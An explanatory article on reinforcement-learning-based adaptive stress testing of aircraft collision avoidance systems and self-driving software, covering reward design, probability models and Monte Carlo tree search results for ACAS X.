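# Reinforcement-learning stress testing of aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and its relation to adversarial attacks

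## Why rare failures are searched for in simulation

Reinforcement-learning stress testing uses computer simulation to look for dangerous failures in aircraft, cars and other machines that operate in unpredictable surroundings. A learning algorithm controls what the machine's designers cannot, such as the movements of other traffic or the errors of a sensor, and receives a numerical reward when the machine fails. Over many simulated runs, the algorithm gets better at causing failures. The best-known form, adaptive stress testing (AST), looks specifically for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

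Stress testing is related to adversarial attacks on machine-learning models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. A stress test also searches for inputs that lead to errors, but among events that could happen by chance, without an attacker.

Real-world testing provides little evidence about mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, with the world's jets flying somewhat more than 75 million hours a year. At that rate a collision occurs roughly every nine years, so accident records give engineers very little data. Flight tests add few encounters; the team developing one collision-avoidance system flew 279 scripted ones. These tests must also keep the aircraft safely apart throughout, so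 they cannot include the dangerous encounters that worry engineers most.

### The parts of a test

In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated two aircraft on converging courses in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Their simulator advances the encounter one second at a time, for up to 50 steps. It contains the system under test, which is the system whose failures the testers want to find. Here that was a prototype of ACAS X, software that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the older standard, in service since 1993.

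The rest of the simulator models the sensors, the pilots and the physics of flight. A statistical model of American airspace, fitted to a large body of radar data, supplies realistic starting positions and flying habits. Each simulated pilot flies as he or she intended until ACAS X issues an instruction, continues for five more seconds, and then complies.

A disturbance is anything random in the surroundings that the tester can set at each time step. In this encounter, the disturbances are the turns, climbs and changes of speed that the pilots choose to make. The failure event is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Most NMACs are not collisions (Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten would be), but the definition is convenient because the simulator can treat each aircraft as a point.

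*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, which leaves about three seconds. The system under test is the driving software, and the failure event is a collision. The pedestrian and the car's imperfect sensors are part of the surroundings. In the original version of this scenario, from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the tester sets six numbers per pedestrian at every step. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The tester can therefore make the pedestrian walk oddly, make the sensors misreport where the pedestrian is, or do both.

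A tester cannot examine the system under test by itself in either example. A collision involves a car and a pedestrian and usually follows several seconds of action and reaction. The tester cannot change the system under test and can only influence events through the disturbances.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three uses for such a simulator. Let x be a complete sequence of disturbances, one per time step, and p(x) its probability under a model of the surroundings.

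- **Falsification** is the search for any x that makes the system violate a requirement, whatever the size of p(x).
- **Most-likely-failure analysis** is the search for the x with the largest p(x) among all those that end in a failure event.
- **Failure-probability estimation** produces a single number, the chance that an x drawn at random from the model ends in a failure event.

A pedestrian at the crossing who sprints sideways into the car while every sensor makes its worst error is a valid answer to the falsification problem, but a nearly useless one, because hardly anyone moves like that and no driving software could cope if they did. A much more probable failure, and one an engineer can fix, is a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at an ordinary pace in front of a car whose software had ignored them until that moment. The failure probability combines both cases with every other way the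 pedestrian could be hit, so an engineer can't tell from the total which contributed most.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It exposes a weakness that engineers can address, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure. This bound applies to each path to failure separately, not to the total probability of failure. If a million different paths each have a probability of one in a billion, the system fails once in a thousand runs on average, even though the most likely failure looks negligible. When the disturbances are continuous quantities such as accelerations, p(x) is a probability density, which can rank paths but is not the probability that a given path occurs.

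### Proof, sampling and search

Formal verification tries to prove that a system never fails, which would make searching for failures unnecessary. It represents the system as a mathematical model and either checks every possible execution or derives the safety property by logic. This is a white-box method, meaning that it uses knowledge of the system's internals. Unlike testing, it can establish that the model has no failures, but it is hard to apply to large systems. Lee and colleagues mention two earlier analyses of ACAS X of this type, one that exhaustively checked a simplified version and one that used an automated theorem prover, and they observe that white-box methods generally have to approximate the real system. The prototype they tested was compiled software with a hidden internal state.

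A second obstacle, which better theorem provers would not remove, is that some failures are unavoidable. A collision avoidance system cannot prevent every near mid-air collision (NMAC), because sensors are noisy and pilots take time to respond. A system that raised the alarm early enough to cover every case would raise it so often that pilots would stop trusting it. The point is even clearer in road traffic, where an oncoming car can always swerve across the line at the last moment. The useful questions are therefore how often failures happen and what they look like.

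Direct random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, estimates how often failures occur. The simulator draws disturbances from the probability model, runs the encounter to its end, and repeats. This is a black-box method, needing only the system's inputs and outputs. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results of one such evaluation, on 5,956,128 simulated encounters. The probability of an NMAC was 1.744 in 10,000 with ACAS X, about a fifth lower than the 2.179 in 10,000 with TCAS. These are rates per encounter, where the model has already placed two aircraft near each other, and the rate per flight would be far smaller. If every encounter counted equally, the ACAS X runs contained about a thousand NMACs, enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent.

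A precise estimate can still depend heavily on the encounters used to produce it. On a different set of 100,000 encounters, the NMAC probability with ACAS X was 1.873 in 100, over a hundred times higher. Engineers therefore often quote a risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. The 2015 paper gives risk ratios of 0.0028 for ACAS X and 0.008 for TCAS, from 1.5 million encounters in which both aircraft carried the same equipment. On those figures, ACAS X cut the remaining risk by about 65 per cent relative to TCAS, compared with about 20 per cent in the larger evaluation above. Estimates for TCAS alone also differ. A risk ratio of 0.008 is a 125-fold reduction, but Katz and colleagues cite a reduction in collision risk of about 62-fold when both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots follow it, and about eightfold when only one aircraft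 has it. Some variation is expected because ACAS X kept changing during these years and the studies were not identical, but each figure also depends on the airspace model used.

Direct simulation is a slow way to collect failures to study. At one NMAC in 5,700 encounters, a hundred examples take more than half a million runs, and if the probability were one in a billion, estimating it would take billions of runs. Someone then has to work out which of the pilots' manoeuvres mattered in each example, because the pilots made a random manoeuvre every second and most had nothing to do with the outcome. The search is harder still when an engineer wants to know whether one particular starting position can lead to an NMAC. Lee and colleagues ran direct simulation from 100 starting positions and found no NMAC from any of them within the computing time they allowed.

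Importance sampling speeds up the estimate by drawing disturbances from an altered distribution q under which failures are more common, then multiplying each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the alteration. If a certain manoeuvre comes up a hundred times too often, an NMAC that depends on it counts for one hundredth. The estimate stays unbiased as long as q gives some chance to every x that leads to failure. Choosing q is hard because the ideal q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, and constructing it requires the failure probability being estimated. A poor choice can produce a few enormous weights and an estimate that varies widely from one batch of runs to the next. In practice, engineers adjust q over several rounds, for instance with the cross-entropy method.

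Falsification searches for an example of failure rather than estimating its probability. An optimisation algorithm tries a sequence of disturbances, measures how close the run came to breaking the requirement, and changes the disturbances to bring the next run closer. This scales to large systems, but failing to find a failure does not prove that none exist. Ordinary falsification also ignores how plausible its example is. According to Lee and colleagues, existing falsification algorithms look for the failure that violates the requirement by the widest margin, which may well be very unlikely.

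AST combines the directed search of falsification with the probability model of random simulation. It outputs a specific sequence of events that ends in failure and, if the search goes well, is close to the most probable such sequence. It does not prove that a system has no failures, and it does not by itself give a failure rate.

### Reinforcement learning as the means of search

The search is difficult because the tester must choose disturbances repeatedly over time. If a tester had only ten disturbances to choose from at each of 50 steps, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. But many sequences begin the same way, so reinforcement learning can use what one run showed about the first twenty seconds of an encounter to choose what to do next in another.

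Reinforcement-learning problems are usually described as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state, an agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state, possibly at random. The agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy is the one that collects the largest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding good policies by trial and error. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes in its definition that the designer supplies rewards without specifying how the agent should accomplish the task.

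In a stress test, the agent is the tester, its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the agent's environment. ACAS X's designers also used a Markov decision process, but its actions are instructions to the pilot, and a collision carries a large penalty. The stress test instead rewards the agent for reaching a near mid-air collision (NMAC), with a further term that favours probable disturbances.

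Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need a great many simulator runs and that its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer add that adaptive stress testing (AST) can settle on a failure that is only locally the most likely, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. Accuracy matters more for AST than for plain falsification, because AST ranks failures entirely by the probabilities that someone wrote into the simulator.

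### From aircraft to cars

Before AST, stress tests of TCAS varied a few parameters of a head-on encounter, such as the aircraft's speeds, and simulated each combination. This can find NMACs, but only those that a few parameters can describe, and it gives little idea of how probable they are. The 2015 paper replaced this parameter sweep with Monte Carlo tree search, then best known from computer Go, and applied it to the prototype of ACAS X supplied by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The testing ran alongside the development of ACAS X, and the testers reported their findings to its developers. In September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS. A longer account of the method appeared that year, with a variant for finding encounters that one system handles and the other does not, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) later published it in a journal.

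Also in 2018, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied AST to driving, presenting the pedestrian crossing at a conference on intelligent vehicles. They kept the formulation and added deep reinforcement learning as a second way of solving it, with a neural network representing the policy. Their driving software was a simple car-following model that did not respond to pedestrians until they were in the road, and they stated that it was not safe. The experiment could therefore show that the search finds bad behaviour in a flawed system, but not how it would perform against a driving system as mature as ACAS X, where failures are far harder to find. Testers have since applied AST to other systems, including, according to Katz and colleagues, flight management systems and large language models.

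## Setting up the search: disturbances, probabilities and rewards

To apply AST to a new system, an engineer has to decide what the search algorithm may control, how probable each of its choices is, what counts as a failure, and how to score a run that comes close to failure. Each decision can change which failure the search returns.

### What the algorithm controls

In the aircraft experiments of Lee and colleagues, the algorithm controls the pilots' manoeuvres. Once a pilot starts to obey an ACAS X instruction, the instruction determines the aircraft's vertical movement, but the algorithm still controls its turns and speed. Nothing else in the simulator is random. The sensors have no noise, the pilots always comply after their delay, and there are no gusts of wind.

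A search can only find failures that its disturbances can produce. Because these experiments assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always followed instructions, they could not find an NMAC caused by random sensor error or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) used a similar encounter, with two aircraft on a collision course, but its disturbances were errors in what the avoidance controller observes. The search therefore looks for a sequence of bad readings that misleads the controller.

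Disturbances can also be physical forces. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a standard control exercise in which a neural network keeps a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The stress-testing algorithm adds a push at every step, and the system fails if the pole tilts too far or the cart strays too far from its starting point.

The engineer also chooses where each run begins. Lee and colleagues keep the aircraft's starting positions fixed during each search, so the probability of a path covers only what happens after the start. For one NMAC, they note that it is unclear how the aircraft could have reached their initial positions. A path can therefore look fairly probable even if the aircraft were unlikely to reach the positions where it starts.

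### The probability model

Engineers can build the probability model from data, as with the airspace model, or from expert judgement. For the pedestrian crossing, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues chose a simple Gaussian (bell-curve) model. All six numbers that the algorithm sets for a pedestrian have an average of zero, so the pedestrian normally keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction, and the sensors are normally right. The variance, which measures how widely a number spreads around its average, is 0.01 for sideways acceleration and 0.1 for the other five.

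These variances largely determine which accidents count as likely in the search. On a natural-log scale, each unit stands for a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In a Gaussian model, a departure of size a from the average lowers the log-probability by a² divided by twice the variance. Accelerating forwards at 1 metre per second squared for one step therefore lowers it by 5 units, and accelerating sideways at the same rate lowers it by 50. With equal variances, the search might well return a different accident. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic model could depend on where the pedestrian and the car are, and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

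The model also treats the disturbances at different steps as independent. This fits faulty sensors poorly, because a faulty sensor tends to stay faulty. If a sensor reports a pedestrian half a metre too far away for ten steps in a row, the model multiplies the probabilities of ten separate errors, although a single fault may have caused them all. The search will then treat persistent faults as much less likely than they are.

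A model fitted to data can still leave out behaviour that affects how likely an event is. Lee and colleagues found NMACs in which one aircraft, flying level, suddenly accelerated vertically towards another that was about to pass. They think these cases are even rarer than their model implies, because ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, and the simulated pilots do not react to those early alerts.

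### Failures and near misses

The engineer defines the failure event as a set of simulator states, usually written E. A run ends when it enters E or reaches the maximum number of steps. E can be as simple as contact between the car and the pedestrian, or the engineer can narrow it to collisions for which the car was responsible. Corso and colleagues also describe signal temporal logic, a formal notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. In this notation, the aircraft requirement is that an NMAC never occurs.

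AST normally treats failure as binary, so a high-speed collision counts the same as a slight touch. Accounting for severity requires changing the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which tests the software that predicts an aircraft's path, uses a single reward at the end of each run that depends on both the severity and the likelihood of the failure.

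Most early runs do not fail, and an algorithm that receives only "no failure" from each of them cannot determine which runs came closer to failing. The miss distance provides that information. For the car, it is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the run, and for the aircraft, it is the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest approach.

Straight-line distance is only a rough guide to an NMAC, which requires two aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft that pass 450 feet apart at the same altitude have an NMAC, but they don't if one passes 150 feet directly above the other. An algorithm guided by straight-line distance may therefore spend time on vertical near misses when a wider pass at the same altitude would already count as a failure.

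Temporal logic offers an alternative called robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the requirement, close to zero when the run barely satisfies it, and negative when the run breaks it. For the NMAC requirement, the robustness at any moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal separation minus 500 and the vertical separation minus 100. The run's robustness is the lowest of these values over time. The pair with one aircraft 150 feet above the other scores +50 and the pair at the same altitude scores −50, so the sign is correct in both cases.

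Corso and colleagues point out that the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate robustness. When two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 800 feet apart vertically, the robustness is 1,500. Closing only the vertical gap leaves it at 1,500, so the algorithm gets no reward for doing so.

### The objective and the reward

With these choices made, the engineer can state the problem exactly. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the disturbances in a run and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ the simulator states in which they occur. AST looks for the disturbances that

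maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in E.

Here p(x | s) is the probability, or probability density, of disturbance x in state s. Reinforcement learning cannot work on this directly, because it maximises a sum of rewards and has no separate way of imposing a condition such as "the run must end in E". Lee and colleagues therefore use a reward with three parts:

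- If the run ends in a failure event, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus B, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance.
- At every step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), the log-probability of the disturbance it chose.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum and keeps the numbers manageable. For one of the NMACs that Lee and colleagues found, 36 seconds into an encounter, the product of the densities is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and its natural logarithm is about −39.8.

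The sum equals the log-probability of the path only if every step has the same weight. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards more. Lee and colleagues set it to 1, which has no effect. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues trained their neural network with a factor of 0.99, as did Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. With that factor, the last step in a run of 50 has about 61 per cent of the weight of the first, so an improbable disturbance is penalized less the later it comes.

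Summing log-densities can also inflate the scores of longer runs, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 and then has a positive logarithm. Under the pedestrian model above, an uneventful step has a log-density of about +2.5, so delaying a collision by ten such steps would add about 25 to the score without making the accident more plausible. An engineer can avoid this by measuring each step's log-density relative to that of the most probable disturbance, so that an uneventful step scores zero.

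### How large the bonus must be

The reward combines two aims, and it finds the most likely failure only if it gives failing priority over being probable. Take a run that fails, with log-probability L_fail, and another that misses, with log-probability L_miss and miss distance d. Their total scores are L_fail + B and L_miss − d. The failure scores higher exactly when

B + d > L_miss − L_fail.

For a failure to earn more reward than a near miss, the bonus for failing plus the miss distance must exceed the drop in log-probability between the two runs. Suppose a car misses a pedestrian by 2 metres in a run with log-probability −40, and the most likely collision has log-probability −95. The collision lowers the log-probability by 55 but avoids the 2-unit penalty for missing, so the bonus must be more than 53.

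| Bonus | Score of the collision | Score of the 2-metre miss | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −95 | −42 | Miss |
| 53 | −42 | −42 | Tie |
| 60 | −35 | −42 | Collision |

If the bonus is too small, even a perfect search would return the near miss, and the engineer might conclude that the car was safe in this scenario. When two runs both fail, both receive the bonus, so the more probable one scores higher, as the objective requires.

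For the final answer to be right, the most likely failure has to outscore every run that misses. Less likely failures can score below some misses without changing that answer. Nobody knows the probability of the most likely failure before the search, so the engineer has to choose a bonus with a wide margin. For example, in a Gaussian model with six disturbances per step, a random run has a log-probability about 3 units per step below that of a run with no disturbances, or about 150 units over 50 steps. If the random run ended in a collision and the undisturbed run missed, the bonus and miss distance would together have to exceed roughly 150 for the collision to rank first.

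The units of the miss distance matter too, because the reward adds a distance to a pure number. Two aircraft that avoid an NMAC are at least 100 feet apart, so the miss distance contributes at least 100 to the left-hand side of the condition if measured in feet, but as little as about 30 if measured in metres.

Lee and colleagues' derivation of the reward obscures this condition. In the last line, they replace the sum of log-probabilities with the product of the probabilities, keep the bonus and miss-distance terms unchanged, and justify the step by the convexity of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, and its curvature is irrelevant here. Because it always increases, the path with the largest sum of logs also has the largest product. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) makes this point about the log-probabilities alone, where it is correct.

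The replacement is not valid when the sum contains other terms. In the car example, the two products are e⁻⁴⁰ and e⁻⁹⁵, both practically zero. With the product, the formula would score the collision at about 0 and the miss at about −2, and so rank the collision first without any bonus. The reward the algorithm actually receives needs a bonus of more than 53 to do the same. The error does not undermine the method, because Lee and colleagues later say that the gap between the bonus and the miss-distance penalty must be sufficiently large.

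Later work usually gives a failure a score of 0 and a miss a penalty of α + β × distance, where α and β are constants. Without discounting, this is the same scheme with the bonus, now called α, subtracted from every run's score, which doesn't change the ranking. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) makes both constants very large so that the algorithm finds a failure before it starts looking for more probable ones. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000, so a run that ends 2 metres from the pedestrian scores −12,000 before the penalty for its disturbances. The collisions they report score between −161 and −1.7, so the condition holds by a wide margin.

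With such large constants, probability hardly matters until the algorithm finds its first collision. Bringing the pedestrian one metre closer gains 1,000 points, several times the total penalty for the least likely collision reported. The first failure may therefore be very improbable, and the algorithm has to work from it towards more likely ones. Leaving out the distance would be worse for the search. If every miss received the same penalty, failures would still be ranked correctly, but the algorithm could not distinguish a close miss from a distant one.

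The signs in these formulas need checking before anyone implements them. Koren and Kochenderfer subtract α and β × distance but then give both constants negative values. As written, this would give the algorithm at least 100,000 points for missing. Corso and colleagues print the log-probability as a cost for the algorithm to minimise, which would favour improbable disturbances. The text around both formulas makes the intended meaning clear.

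Outside reinforcement learning, an optimiser can score a whole run at once, which allows a simpler rule. Corso and colleagues give a cost function, to be minimised, that equals the usual safety measure for runs that do not fail and −p(x) for runs that do. If the safety measure is never negative for a safe run, every failure scores lower than every safe run, and there is no bonus to tune. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes this form as ideal but notes that subtracting λp(x) from the safety measure of every run, with a constant λ, may be easier to optimise. The engineer then has to choose λ, which is awkward when p(x) is tiny. For the NMAC with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, λ would have to be about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the term to change the cost by one unit.

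### When a proxy replaces the probability

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance M instead of the log-probability. M measures how far a disturbance lies from the average, in units of its normal spread. For a single number, M is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several independent numbers, it is the square root of the sum of the squares of those distances. A step whose disturbance equals the average has M = 0, so long runs no longer gain reward from uneventful steps.

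The Mahalanobis distance M rises as a disturbance becomes less probable, so it ranks single disturbances correctly. Summing M over several steps can rank sequences incorrectly, because the log-probability of a Gaussian disturbance is −M²/2 plus a constant. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues instead give each step a reward of −log(1 + M), and Koren and Kochenderfer use −M.

Suppose two four-step paths both end in a collision. In one, the pedestrian makes a single violent movement with M = 4 and otherwise walks normally. In the other, the pedestrian drifts slightly off course at every step, with M = 1 each time.

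| Score per step | One step of M = 4, three of M = 0 | Four steps of M = 1 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −M²/2 (Gaussian log-probability) | −8 | −2 | Four small movements |
| −M | −4 | −4 | Tie |
| −log(1 + M) | −1.61 | −2.77 | One violent movement |

Under the engineer's model, the gentle drift is e⁶, or about 400, times more probable than the violent movement. The score −M rates the two paths equally, and −log(1 + M) ranks the violent movement higher. With each further standard deviation in the same step, the Gaussian log-probability falls by more than it did for the one before, −M falls by the same amount, and −log(1 + M) falls by less. The logarithmic score therefore encourages the algorithm to concentrate the whole disturbance in one step.

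The logarithmic score also penalizes small disturbances too heavily. Fifty steps with M = 0.1 lower it by about 4.8, but lower the Gaussian log-probability by only 0.25. This matters for the crossing experiment, where Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compare search methods by this score and attribute much of the difference to small sensor errors that add up over a long run. A better score in their results does not necessarily mean a more probable accident. Using −M²/2 would avoid both problems and needs only information that the proxy already uses.

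### What the simulator has to provide

The search algorithm needs very little access to the simulator. Lee and colleagues specify three functions:

- **Initialise** returns the simulator to its starting state.
- **Step** applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and reports the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.
- **Is-terminal** reports whether the run is over.

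Separate code turns these outputs into a reward. The system under test remains a black box, but the simulator around it has to report probabilities, so the flight-management study calls its simulator a grey box. The documentation for AdaStress, an open-source AST package, uses the term for a closer connection, in which the algorithm draws the random values itself and passes them to the simulator.

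None of the three functions reveals the simulator's state (everything that affects what happens next). If the algorithm has access to the full state, the search is an ordinary Markov decision process and standard methods apply. Often it doesn't have this access, as with the compiled ACAS X prototype, which keeps information in memory between calls.

Hidden state matters because two situations can look the same and develop differently. For example, the aircraft may have identical positions and speeds in two runs. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb four seconds ago, and the pilot will start to climb in another second. In the other, ACAS X has not yet issued an instruction. The same disturbance can lead to an NMAC in one run and a safe pass in the other, but an algorithm given only positions and speeds would treat the two runs as the same situation.

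Even the simple crossing has some hidden state. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues give their neural network each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car, but not the estimates that the car's tracker carries over from earlier steps to smooth its sensor readings.

Lee and colleagues solve this by letting the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which gives it control of all the randomness. From the same initial state, the same sequence of seeds then always produces the same run, including the contents of ACAS X's memory. The sequence so far therefore fully determines the hidden state, so the algorithm can use the sequence as its state instead. Each new choice adds one seed to the sequence, so the next state depends only on the current one and the new seed, as a Markov decision process requires. To return to an earlier situation, the algorithm restarts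 the simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

Replaying takes time, since going back to step 30 means simulating the first 30 steps again. Histories are also less efficient than true states, because when two different sequences of manoeuvres bring the aircraft into the same situation, the algorithm treats the results as different situations and may have to learn about each one separately.

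The method works only if the algorithm controls every random element and the system under test responds deterministically, a requirement Koren and Kochenderfer state explicitly. If driving software made some random choices, the same history could lead to a collision on one replay and a miss on the next. The algorithm would then maximise an average score over several possible outcomes, and the sequence it returned might not reproduce the failure.

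## Searching aircraft encounters with Monte Carlo tree search

A tester can replay any encounter from its seeds. To choose which seeds to try, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which records the sequences it has tried and runs more simulations on those that have scored well. The recorded sequences form a tree whose root is the start of the encounter. Each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation produced by the sequence of seeds leading to it.

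A tree search for Go has at most 361 moves to choose from at each turn. A random number generator accepts far more seeds than any search could try, and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated behaviour. If seed 501 makes a pilot turn gently, seed 502 might make the pilot climb steeply. The algorithm therefore cannot improve a good seed by adjusting it slightly, and can only reuse it or draw another.

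### One run of the algorithm

Each iteration of the search simulates one complete encounter:

1. The algorithm restarts the simulator and moves down the tree, one time step per node. At each node it draws a new random seed if the node has fewer than k × N^α seeds so far. N is the number of times the search has visited the node, and k and α are constants.
2. It then chooses the seed with the largest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that runs collected from this step onwards after using the seed, n is the number of those runs, and c is a constant. A new seed has n = 0 and an infinite score, so the algorithm tries it at once.
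3. When the sequence of seeds is one that the tree does not yet contain, the algorithm adds a node for it.
4. From the new node it performs a rollout, drawing a fresh random seed at every step until an NMAC occurs or the time runs out.
5. It adds up the rewards and updates Q and n for every seed it used inside the tree. If the total is the highest so far, it saves the whole sequence of seeds, including those from the rollout.

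The formula in step 2 is the upper-confidence rule. Its square-root term is large for seeds with few runs, so the algorithm occasionally returns to seeds that did badly at first. The limit in step 1 is called progressive widening. Without it, the algorithm would try a new seed at every visit and never rerun one, so the search would amount to random simulation.

Saving the best sequence separately matters because the tree does not store the rollouts, and the best path nearly always ends with one. It also helps because the tester wants the single best path, while Q is an average. Suppose one seed has led to nine runs that missed by 1,000 feet and one NMAC, and another has led to ten runs that missed by 500 feet. Without the log-probabilities and the failure bonus, the first seed averages −900 and the second −500. The algorithm will favour the second, although only the first has produced a failure.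 The saved record keeps the NMAC, but the search may not return to the first seed to find a more probable version of it.

Averaging also makes some reward functions unusable. In Koren and colleagues' summary, the aircraft test gives an infinite penalty to any run without a failure and does not use miss distance. With that reward, one safe run would make the average minus infinity for every seed it used, and the averages would no longer distinguish good branches from bad ones. The reward that Lee and colleagues describe avoids this by including miss distance.

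### What 2,000 runs can cover

For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5, α to 0.85 and c to 100, and gave each starting position 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. With these values, the widening rule allows a node about 4 seeds after 10 visits, 25 after 100 and 320 after 2,000. The root therefore ends up with about 320 seeds, each used about six times on average.

Six runs build only a small tree below a seed. The first run creates the seed's node, and the other five try about two seeds for the next second of the encounter, so each of those gets two or three runs. If the runs were spread evenly, the tree would be about four steps deep, and random rollouts would choose the remaining 46 steps. In practice, the tree grows deeper along the branches that score well. With c at 100, the search keeps choosing a root seed with 100 runs over one with six if the first seed's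 average reward is at least 85 points higher, which is 85 feet of miss distance if the simulator measures it in feet. Even so, 2,000 runs add at most 2,000 nodes, and rollouts choose most of a typical path.

Rollouts sample manoeuvres from the pilot model's probabilities, so a manoeuvre with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring at second 30 will probably not occur then in any of 2,000 runs. The search is therefore likely to miss any NMAC that depends on that manoeuvre.

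The rollouts also limit how probable the returned path can be. Each simulated pilot randomly chooses a change of speed, a vertical rate and a turn rate every second, so a 50-second encounter between two aircraft involves about 300 random numbers. A random draw of that many numbers is far less probable than the most probable combination. The search can return the best path it has sampled, but it cannot shift all 300 numbers towards their most probable values while keeping the collision. Deep reinforcement learning, which testers later used for driving, can adjust the size of a disturbance directly.

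Lee and colleagues note that tree search with progressive widening converges to the best path as the number of runs grows without limit. That guarantee offers little assurance at 2,000 runs, so it is safer to read "most likely failure path" as the most likely one the search found.

### NMACs between two aircraft

Both aircraft in these tests carried the same prototype of ACAS X. It typically issues its first instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. It also messages the other aircraft so that the two do not both climb or both descend. If the situation gets worse, it can strengthen the instruction to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it. The simulated pilots took five seconds to react to a first instruction and three seconds to react to a change.

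These delays use up much of the warning time. A pilot in level flight starts to climb five seconds after the instruction, accelerates upward at a quarter of g, and needs another three seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. By then the aircraft has gained only about 40 feet. It reaches the 100 feet that would prevent an NMAC 10 to 11 seconds after the instruction.

The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting positions. For the other 82, it is unknown whether an NMAC was impossible or the search failed to find one. The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, and a longer search would probably have raised it.

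Lee and colleagues gave direct random simulation and tree search the same computing time on 100 starting positions. Random simulation found no NMACs, while tree search found more as the time limit rose. Because they matched computing time rather than the number of runs, the comparison includes the time spent maintaining the tree.

That comparison favors tree search partly because the starting positions are fixed. An engineer who only wants a collection of NMACs can draw a new starting position for every run. In the large evaluation of ACAS X, about one encounter in 5,700 ended in an NMAC. At that rate, 200,000 random runs, as many as tree search used for its 100 starting positions, would produce about 35 NMACs. This estimate is rough because the evaluation was a separate study of a later build, but it suggests that tree search is most useful for finding out whether one particular situation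 can end in an NMAC, and how.

Lee and colleagues sorted the NMACs by hand. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued an instruction but before the pilot began to follow it. In one case ACAS X told a pilot to climb, and by the time the pilot responded, the aircraft had passed below the other one and was climbing towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay left too little time. The two aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the encounter further. Like this one, most of the NMACs had several causes.

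In another case, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended quickly. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's full motion from its distance, direction and altitude, so a fast turn can leave little warning. In other NMACs, a pilot moved against the instruction during the five-second delay and then obeyed it. ACAS X resolved most encounters of this type, and the pilot usually had to manoeuvre very aggressively to cause an NMAC.

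Many of these cases depend on pilots flying in ways that real pilots rarely do, and none points clearly to a programming error. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then issue more alerts. The search gives them examples of failures under the current trade-off, but they need alert rates and failure probabilities to decide whether to change it.

### Three aircraft and a known fault

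For encounters with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The search found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting positions, using 1,000 runs for each instead of the 2,000 used for two aircraft. The rate for two aircraft was lower, at 18 per cent, but the experiments also differed in starting positions and search effort. With only 100 starts in each, the seven-point gap could also be due to chance.

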